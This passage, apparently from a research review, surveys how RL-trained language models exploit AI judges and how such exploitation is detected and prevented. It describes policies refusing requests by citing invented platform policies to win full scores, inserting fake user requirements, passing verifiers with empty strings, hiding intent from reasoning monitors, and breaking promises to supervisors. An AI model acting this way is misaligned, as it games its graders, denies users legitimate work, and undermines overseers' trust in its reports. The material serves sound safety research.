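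The finding that policies did not exploit the judge without seeding is the least likely to carry over to larger policies. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed into "Thought process:" with no seeding. Larger policies may also produce patterns that nobody thought to list, and nobody can calculate an exposure for those in advance.

Even known patterns can be too rare to measure. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, the model could still produce it up to about 0.075% of the time. In a separate study, EleutherAI tried to estimate rarer behavior by starting a model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text by itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. The method missed exploits in which innocent-looking reasoning happened to end in exploitative code, and most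 early exploits were of this kind.

The *trend* in the estimates was more useful. From the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the 6 cases in which an exploit became common from the 10 in which it didn't. But most of that task was distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data, and the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning. EleutherAI has not shown that the method works in reinforcement learning, where nobody knows in advance which exploits to look for.

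## Can the stricter judge be fooled as well?

Most of the experiments so far detect exploitation by comparing the training judge with a stricter one. If both judges' scores are quality plus bias on the same scale, with the noise averaged out, then

training score − reference score = training judge's bias − reference judge's bias

Subtracting the stricter judge's score from the training judge's score cancels out quality and any bias the judges share. A widening gap is therefore good evidence that the policy is exploiting its training judge. But a small gap can mean either that the policy is exploiting neither judge or that it is exploiting both in the same way.

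### The refusals that earned full marks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came across a trick of this kind. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as the gold standard. Theirs was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which writes out its reasoning before scoring a response from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave only a score, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.

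The researchers trained three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored them on 1,000 new prompts. The policies eventually got nearly full marks from their training judges, but their gold scores depended on the kind of training judge. Agreement is measured on ordinary responses, and 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold score |
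|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasons without having imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses doesn't explain the difference. The two 4B judges were less than a point apart on this measure, and the 14B judges scored higher than both.

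With the imitating judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the resulting models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write text. It added a line marking the end of the response, a comment that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that banned essays, personal development plans and 350-word texts. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9.

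The judge's prompt already included an instruction to rate responses crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues added rules against this particular trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

From the scores alone, this run looked like a success. The gold score didn't fall as the training score rose, which is the usual warning sign. The prompts were new, so memorisation couldn't explain the result. A separate benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, also seemed to confirm it. On the creative-writing part, where GPT-4.1 compares two responses, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, it scored only 39.1%.

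Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. It used a different trick, extending the user's request with requirements its own response already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and mark the other response down for missing them.

The most likely explanation is that the judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning also acquired its flaws, so a policy that learned to fool the copy could fool the original. The other judges had different flaws, and exploiting those didn't fool the gold judge. But imitation doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 was fooled without having been imitated. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another developer would also have been fooled.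 The policies trained from Qwen models also did worse on Arena-Hard, so the result depends on the policy too.

### What the other checks can miss

Exact match, which compares final answers, wouldn't have accepted an invented policy, so Zhou used it to audit a persuasive model. But it works only where there is a definite answer, ignores the working, and rejects many right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. If training teaches a model the notation that a checker expects, the model's measured accuracy will rise even if its mathematics hasn't improved.

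Unit tests more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs, because they check a program only on the inputs that somebody thought to include. One attack described in the survey looked for repairs known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Even a formal proof checker has this problem, because it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem people meant to pose.

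A panel of models from several developers should catch the quirks of any one member. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only one bad response in a thousand, but if they fall for the same tricks, it could be as many as one in ten. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. A common formula for n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

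effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, two effective votes out of nine would mean a correlation of about 0.44. The panel's voting rule also matters. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' unanimity rule, a trick that fooled only one panel member would not have counted as exploitation.

Judges without a rubric can detect faults that a rubric leaves out, but rewording their prompt can reverse the result, as seen earlier. They are also no safer from manipulation. Liu and colleagues' gold judge had only general instructions when it gave the refusals full marks.

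### Can training teach a model to mislead people?

People would have seen at once that a refusal was not the essay they had asked for, but they are worse at finding errors that take time to check. As described earlier, Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after a model had trained with RLHF. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

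Many researchers took the 2024 study as evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts critique, disputes that, based on an examination of the code and a partial rerun of the experiment. In the reading task, the policy had to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut the stories to a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not recognise a correct answer but could still reward a persuasive argument.

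The critics then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, which is chance. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but something else in the original set-up also contributed to accuracy falling as the reward rose.

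Wen and colleagues had defended the limited information as realistic, since people with little time can't check a long text either. That is true of some human evaluation, but it's an unusual way to train a model, and the paper didn't mention that the stories had been cut.

The critique doesn't refute all of the original finding. People did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers, and the critics didn't repeat the human study. They reran only one of the three training set-ups and measured accuracy, not how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. A model can answer more questions correctly and still make its mistakes harder to spot. The code also cut off about a third of the prompts in the programming task, but the critics didn't retrain that model. The safest reading is that a policy can learn to mislead people when persuasion is the easiest way to raise its reward, as in Zhou's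 experiments. It is unclear how often that happens in a well-built RLHF pipeline.

### One set of answers, four different results

A measurement can go wrong even with an answer key instead of a judge. The program that compares a model's answer with the key first has to find that answer in the text. It does this with an *answer extractor*, and different extractors search different parts of the text.

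Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested how much this matters by rescoring the same outputs with several extractors. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the test was 500 multiple-choice science questions. On one of them, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer but wrote the letter B inside a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. These are the gains in accuracy that each extractor reported:

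| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 |
| In the box or in a clear statement such as "the answer is" | +9.8 |
| In the box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The same training run looks like a large success, a modest one, no change or a slight failure. Lyu, who wrote the extractor that gave 9.8 points, says this figure is too high because the extractor missed some of the original model's answers.

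Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but only 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor on the same outputs. So 82% of the apparent gain came from where the models put their answers. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead. It was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, so the problem is not universal. Lyu generated new outputs for all the tests, so these percentages don't apply directly to the gains that the models' developers published.

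The result can also depend on how the evaluator draws answers from the model. With *sampling*, the model picks each word at random according to its probability. With *greedy decoding*, it always picks the most probable word. Suppose a test has two questions with one-word answers, and the model gives each question either the right answer or one particular wrong one. Before training, its chances of being right are 51% and 5%, and afterwards they are 48% and 40%. Under sampling, its average accuracy rises from 28% to 44%. Under greedy decoding, its accuracy falls from 50% to 0%, because the wrong answer is now more likely for both questions.

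Something similar happened in a small GRPO run on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 26.5% to 32.5% under sampling but fell from 46% to 32% under greedy decoding. The size of the fall is very uncertain because the greedy test had only 50 questions and used a different grader.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

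Even a real rise in accuracy doesn't show that the policy learned anything from its judge. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were based on the correct answers.

Random rewards are as likely to favour a response as to count against it, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that stops pushing a word's probability once it has moved too far, often by about 20% of its previous value. If a word has a probability of 90%, the limits are 72% and 108%, and only the lower one can be reached because a probability can't exceed 100%. Clipping therefore blocks some of the downward pushes on a common word but none of the upward ones, so random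 rewards make common habits more common. This model had a habit of working through problems by writing program code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

Part of the gain may have other causes. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones, and found that most of the reported scores were too low. An understated starting score makes any later gain look larger. The models may also have memorised test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had probably seen some popular test sets before this stage of training.

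Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which suggested that the problem was mostly confined to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this less certain. In its experiments, random rewards raised the accuracy of an OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the training prompts contained a general instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

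A claim that a judge's feedback improved a model therefore needs several comparisons:

- **The starting model, measured fairly.** The evaluator should use the same prompt, decoding and extractor before and after training, and check how often the extractor finds an answer in the starting model's responses. Lyu recommends reporting that rate and rescoring the outputs with a second extractor.
- **A run with random rewards.** Everything else should stay the same, so that any gain comes from the training procedure and not from the judge.
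- **A run that rewards only the format.** According to Lyu, a reward just for putting an answer in a box gave Shao and colleagues' model 13.8 points, about half the gain from correct answers.
- **A run with a trusted reward, where one exists.** This shows how much the policy could have learned. Without it, a judge can get the blame for a task or response format that left little room to improve.
- **Repeats with other random seeds, another model family and new test questions.** These guard against luck, one family's habits and memorised answers.

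Comparing results with a random-reward run can change the conclusion. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards improved the score by only 7.7 points more than random ones did, but in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiment, random rewards produced only about a tenth of the gain.

None of these runs would have exposed the invented policies. If the same gold judge had scored every run, the model that refused to write essays would probably have scored highest, and the researchers would still have had to read its responses to find out why.

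## How can exploitation be detected while training is under way?

Liu and colleagues found the invented policies by reading responses after training had ended. Finding such a trick earlier would let a developer stop the run, repair the judge or go back to an earlier checkpoint. A developer could run a stricter judge at every checkpoint, but this takes a lot of compute, and the stricter judge may share the training judge's flaws. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of exploitation elsewhere, including in the model's probabilities, its reasoning and the training logs. They have mostly tested their detectors on loopholes they planted themselves, so it is hard to know how well the detectors would work on new ones.

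### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

Besides their panel of three models, Mahmoud and colleagues used the *self-internalization gap*, a signal that takes less compute because it needs no judge. The idea is that a policy that has learned what a rubric requires should answer in much the same way whether or not it can see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the prompt and had the policy write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy found each response with the rubric and without it:

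gap = average of [log P(response | prompt) − log P(response | prompt and rubric)]

The gap is the log probability of a response without the rubric minus its log probability with the rubric, each averaged per token so that long responses don't count for more. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. The gap is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy's behaviour without the rubric comes to resemble its behaviour with it. Its size estimates the per-token KL divergence between the two.

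In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly. A better test is whether the gap shows when to stop training. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. In all four runs, its peak came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or right next to the final checkpoint every time, so it gave no signal to stop earlier.

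A margin of 100 steps is wide in a run of about 450, and one can recognise a peak only after it has passed. However, the same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers ruled out response length as the explanation.

The exploits in these runs arose from GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes rather than being planted, which makes this a more realistic test than most. But the gap can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, as if the policy were still improving, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the original model's answers.

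### Searching the training logs

A developer may have only the logs of a run. Wang and colleagues used CHERRL, their environment with planted bonuses, to test whether an AI agent could find the onset of exploitation from logs alone. The agent is a language model with tools for reading responses, running Python code and tracking its hypotheses. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy scores from each training step, but not the clean score or the bonus, and it is not told which feature earns the bonus.

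In a successful search, the agent usually starts by comparing responses from early and late in the run. If the late ones share a suspicious feature, such as the phrase "feel free", the agent counts how often it appears at several steps in between, then looks more closely at the steps where the count begins to rise.

The table compares the agent with a simpler monitor that uses the same language model. The monitor assesses each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, reading three responses from each along with the policy's reasoning. The ranges show how much the known onset depends on the choice of thresholds.

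| Task | Rewarded feature | Known onset (range) | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench | "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

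The agent's errors in dating the onset of exploitation total 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the rigid format, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define. The simple monitor missed exploitation in half the runs, and showing it the proxy scores didn't help. One friendly closing sentence looks harmless, so a monitor that assesses each step separately is unlikely to flag it. The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code also detected exploitation in every run but dated its onset less reliably. With Claude Opus as its model, it placed the onset of the rigid format at step 121, 180 steps too early.

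The agent costs only about five cents per run, but it was tested on completed logs, which made detection easier than in real monitoring. It could compare the first responses with later ones in which the trick was already everywhere. At step 95 of a live run, it would have had only the first few examples of "feel free" to work from.

Its diagnoses were also less accurate than its timing. In the "feel free" run, it cited that phrase as evidence but identified growing length as the exploit. A developer who responded by penalising length might have left the phrase in place.

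All six test runs contained exploitation, so the false-alarm rate could not be measured from them. CHERRL had also produced two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, and these would have been a natural way to check for false alarms. The agent had to discover each feature itself, but the researchers who planted the features also gave it tools for spotting signs of known tricks. An exploit nobody on the team had anticipated would be a harder test.

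### Changing form and content separately

Training logs can show that a feature is becoming more common in responses, but not whether the judge rewards it. To test that, one can change the feature in a response and have the judge score it again. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) proposes the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes a response's form and content separately.

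Scoring altered versions of an answer can show whether the judge is rewarding form over content. For example, a confident, neatly formatted answer about stopping a nosebleed could be rewritten once with the same advice but no headings or confident tone, and once with the same headings and tone but wrong advice. A sound judge should give the first version about the same score as the original and the second a much lower one. If the first version's score drops sharply and the second's barely changes, the original owed its score to its form. Su's reformatting test used only the first kind of change. Adding the second is useful because a judge that gave every response full marks would pass the first.

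The method depends on changing one thing without the other, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does the rewriting. It may also miss tricks that are part of the content. Removing the invented policy from one of Liu and colleagues' refusals would presumably have lowered its score, and the test would have counted the drop as a proper response to content.

The paper reports a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged cases that really are exploitation) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of exploitation that the detector flags) in reinforcement learning environments. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reported the same two percentages for a different system, a set of six detectors that did not alter anything. Two of the six compared the proxy reward with the true reward, which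 a developer training against an AI judge doesn't have. Three experts had labelled the 2,156 test episodes, which came from settings such as Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. The figures are poor evidence for the stress test until somebody explains the coincidence, and in any case they don't cover language models.

Even if the detector's precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7% are sound, most of its alarms could be false when exploitation is rare. If half of the test episodes involved exploitation, those figures would mean that the detector wrongly flagged about 22.5% of the episodes without exploitation. Early in a run, exploitation might make up only 5% of responses, and with the same error rates, about five in six alarms would be false.

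### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of exploitation. This works when the policy discusses what it is doing, which is more likely when the exploit takes some work. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* when they planted the correct answers to mathematics problems in the prompts. If the hint was itself a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12, the policy had to work it out in writing, and a 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch it. The monitor did poorly when the policy could copy the answer directly.

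Training can also remove the evidence of exploitation. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that when the monitor's verdict counts towards the reward, a policy under strong optimisation pressure can learn to hide its intent while it keeps exploiting the reward. The policy can satisfy the monitor either by giving up the exploit or by no longer writing about it, and training reinforces both. A fall in the monitor's alarms therefore may not mean that the exploitation has stopped.

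Penalising or discarding the responses that a detector flags may teach the policy to evade the detector, whether it reads the model's reasoning or measures something else.

### Measuring how early the answer is fixed

Wang, Joshi and colleagues' detector ignores the content of the reasoning and relies on the assumption that exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. A policy that exploits one should therefore be ready to answer early, even if it keeps writing.

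A method called TRACE cuts off the policy's reasoning at several points and forces the policy to answer each time. It plots the average reward for these answers against the percentage of the reasoning completed, and uses the area under the curve as the score. The area is about 0.8 if the forced answers earn the reward from the 20% mark onwards, and about 0.1 if they earn it only from the 90% mark. TRACE flags a response when its score is higher than the policy's average before training.

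The researchers planted four loopholes:

- In mathematics, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number.
- In another mathematics run, the verifier accepted any negative number.
- In programming, the prompt contained a solution, with an instruction not to cheat.
- In another programming run, the verifier accepted any program that contained the word "else".

To identify the responses that relied on a hint, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the policy then failed. For the other two loopholes, they rescored the responses with a correct verifier.

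Detection was measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On a 3-billion-parameter policy that had learned to use the disguised answers in mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0 and the monitor that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. With the planted programming solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence were much the same whether or not the policy was exploiting a loophole.

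The negative-number loophole shows why reading the reasoning can fail to reveal exploitation. The policy worked through the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the answer only at the end. But when TRACE forced it to answer early, its answers were already negative.

TRACE can also help find a loophole that nobody has described. In one test, about a quarter of the training problems contained the disguised answer. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem numbers. It couldn't do so when they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead. This is some evidence that the method works on unknown exploits, though the researchers had planted this loophole and it was a simple one.

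TRACE has two weaknesses when a policy is trained against an AI judge. First, it works by cutting the policy's reasoning short, so the policy has to write some. With the "else" loophole, the smallest policy stopped reasoning, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did when it answered only "Thought process:". Second, TRACE depends on the exploit being easier than the task, but writing a fluent proof with one false step may take as much reasoning as writing a correct one. None of the four loopholes was in an AI judge, so the experiments don't show whether TRACE would detect a policy exploiting a judge's errors.

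### Fingerprints from gradients

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIFT, a method that uses information from inside the network. For each response, GRIFT calculates a gradient, the small change to the weights that would make that response more likely. These gradients can differ even when two responses read alike.

Full gradients are too large to compare, so GRIFT calculates them only for small added components in five layers and compresses each result into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. An algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits. In the experiments, a strong language model filled the expert's role and was not told what the loophole was. GRIFT scores every other response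 by how close its fingerprint is to each centre.

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on checkpoints from when exploitation had begun but was not yet dominant. Its F1 was around 80% on logic puzzles and programming problems, compared with about 60% for TRACE. A monitor that read the model's reasoning reached about 40% on the puzzles and 10% on the programming problems. In mathematics, TRACE reached at most 53% in the early steps, far below its near-perfect result in the earlier study. That study began measuring the policy once its reward exceeded that of an honestly trained policy, when exploitation was probably more obvious.

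The logic puzzles are the most interesting case because nobody planted a loophole in them. They were multiple-choice questions, so a policy could earn the reward by guessing correctly after faulty reasoning. However, GPT-5 was used to label responses as exploitation based on their reasoning, so the 80% figure partly measures agreement with another AI judge.

GRIFT's accuracy fell once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because its clustering algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size. The same tendency could cause errors at the start of a run. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even if every response is honest, so only the expert's reading would prevent a false alarm. Runs without a loophole would have tested this, but the evaluation concentrated on runs with a known one.

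### Does the model pursue what its grader rewards?

The detectors so far detect exploitation that has already happened. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tried to measure a tendency that might lead to it. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one trying to do what they want.

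A model's written reasoning is not enough to establish whether it is aware of being graded. According to the paper, Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading.

To separate the two kinds of model, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, which state that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy gets documents that state the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

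gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If one copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Similar tests set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, which represents the developer.

The documents state that users want the opposite of what the grader prefers, so a shift towards the grader's preference can't be an attempt to please users. Without that statement, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might reasonably infer that users like them too, and switch to please the users. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and started using them.

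Putting the claims in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the users' style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. They also tested honesty with a task in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish without it.

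| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Nearly all of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

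This method has been better tested on unfamiliar cases than most. Redwood Research, another safety group, had independently trained two models to exploit their rewards. The average gap was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less for the other model, which was based on Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post, reports that these results match Redwood's own view of how strongly each model had learned to exploit its reward.

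The test is too slow to use at every step because each comparison requires fine-tuning two copies of the model, each on about 20 million tokens. It also can't replace a detector of exploitation, because a small policy that has learned by trial and error to write "{" may have no beliefs about a grader. Such a policy would probably show no gap even while its judge accepted every answer.

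## Which changes to the judge make it harder to exploit?

Once a developer has found a trick, the most direct fix is to train the judge to reject it. Zhao and colleagues did this after their training run collapsed into producing "Thought process:". They had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled the fragments as wrong. In a typical fragment, GPT-4o-mini says only that the solution will find the mode, the median and the average. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set, and called the result Master-RM.

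The table compares Master-RM with the original model and with a judge that other researchers fine-tuned from the original on only the ordinary examples. The false-positive rates are for the ten empty strings on five datasets.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest for any one string | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
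| Master-RM (ordinary examples and fragments) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Most of the fall in the average rate came with the ordinary examples, although the prompt changed at the same time. The fragments did more to lower the highest rate, which matters more in training. Accuracy on real attempts hardly changed, so Master-RM had not simply learned to reject answers indiscriminately.

None of the ten strings appeared in the training data. The training fragments were English sentences, yet Master-RM also rejected colons, blank spaces and the Japanese word for "solution". Its training therefore carried over to new tricks, but only to other answers with no content. Catching an arithmetic slip in a full solution is a different problem, and Zhao and colleagues leave even the stock phrases that end a piece of reasoning to future work. They also didn't train a policy against Master-RM. When Lyu and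 colleagues blocked one pattern, another soon replaced it, so a developer may have to repeat this kind of repair many times.

### Verifiers that give only a verdict

Asking a judge to reason before it gives a verdict can make it worse. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B do this and took the majority of five verdicts, its false-positive rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate on mixed subjects from 51.4% to 5.3%, but didn't help it on GSM8K. Taking the majority of one judge's verdicts reduces random error but doesn't correct the judge's bias.

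Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers, which output a verdict without any reasoning that a bad answer could steer. They trained a policy against one, xVerify-3B, which had accepted only 0.4% of their bad answers. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the policy's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems was still rising at the end. This is better evidence than a test on fixed strings, but it is only one run. In another run, the policy didn't exploit the small reasoning model that had accepted 12.3% of the bad answers, so one run without exploitation doesn't prove that a verifier is robust.

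Their hybrid verifier, which combines fixed rules with a model, rejects fewer correct answers and increases training time by 25.7%, but it doesn't address exploitation. It accepts any answer that either part accepts, so an answer that is just a brace fails the rules but can still pass the model. The verifier that the policy exploited with braces was part of a hybrid.

Fixed rules can also replace the AI judge for some criteria in a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check the criteria they can and, for each remaining criterion, shows the judge only the relevant evidence. If a criterion concerns the dose of a medicine, for example, the judge might see the sentences about dosage but not a closing paragraph that praises the answer.

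### Why a panel can share a blind spot

Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each judge's score is quality plus a bias they all share and an error of its own. Averaging over n judges divides the variance of the individual errors by n but leaves the shared bias unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. If the judges are unbiased and their errors are independent, the policy's expected gold reward approaches the best possible, and the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the judges share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is best for the biased average score.

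Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. If three reward models give a response 8, 4 and 3, the average is 5 and the lowest score is 3. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both rules, along with the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Taking the lowest score should prevent overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

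In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found many cases in which every reward model in an ensemble made the same error. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but disagreed about the outputs of trained policies, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. The team also used reward models to pick the best of several summaries. The chosen summaries beat the untrained policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble of five from different runs.

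The more varied ensembles also made overoptimisation rarer in reinforcement learning, but some patterns in the outputs still became more common. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data and roughly 50% of responses after training against the ensemble, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all err in the same direction on outputs far from their training data.

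Those reward models were all trained on the same preferences, so judges from different developers might do better. Zhou gave the persuasive GSM8K answers to Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it.

| Answers from | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 44% | 75% |
| The trained policy | 55% | 64% |

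The 55% comes from the training run with the smallest effect, and the average over three runs was 65%. Most of the problem is that training against one judge raised the false-positive rates of all three, and only a small part is that their errors coincided. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, they would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers unanimously, because two of them accepted more than 90% each.

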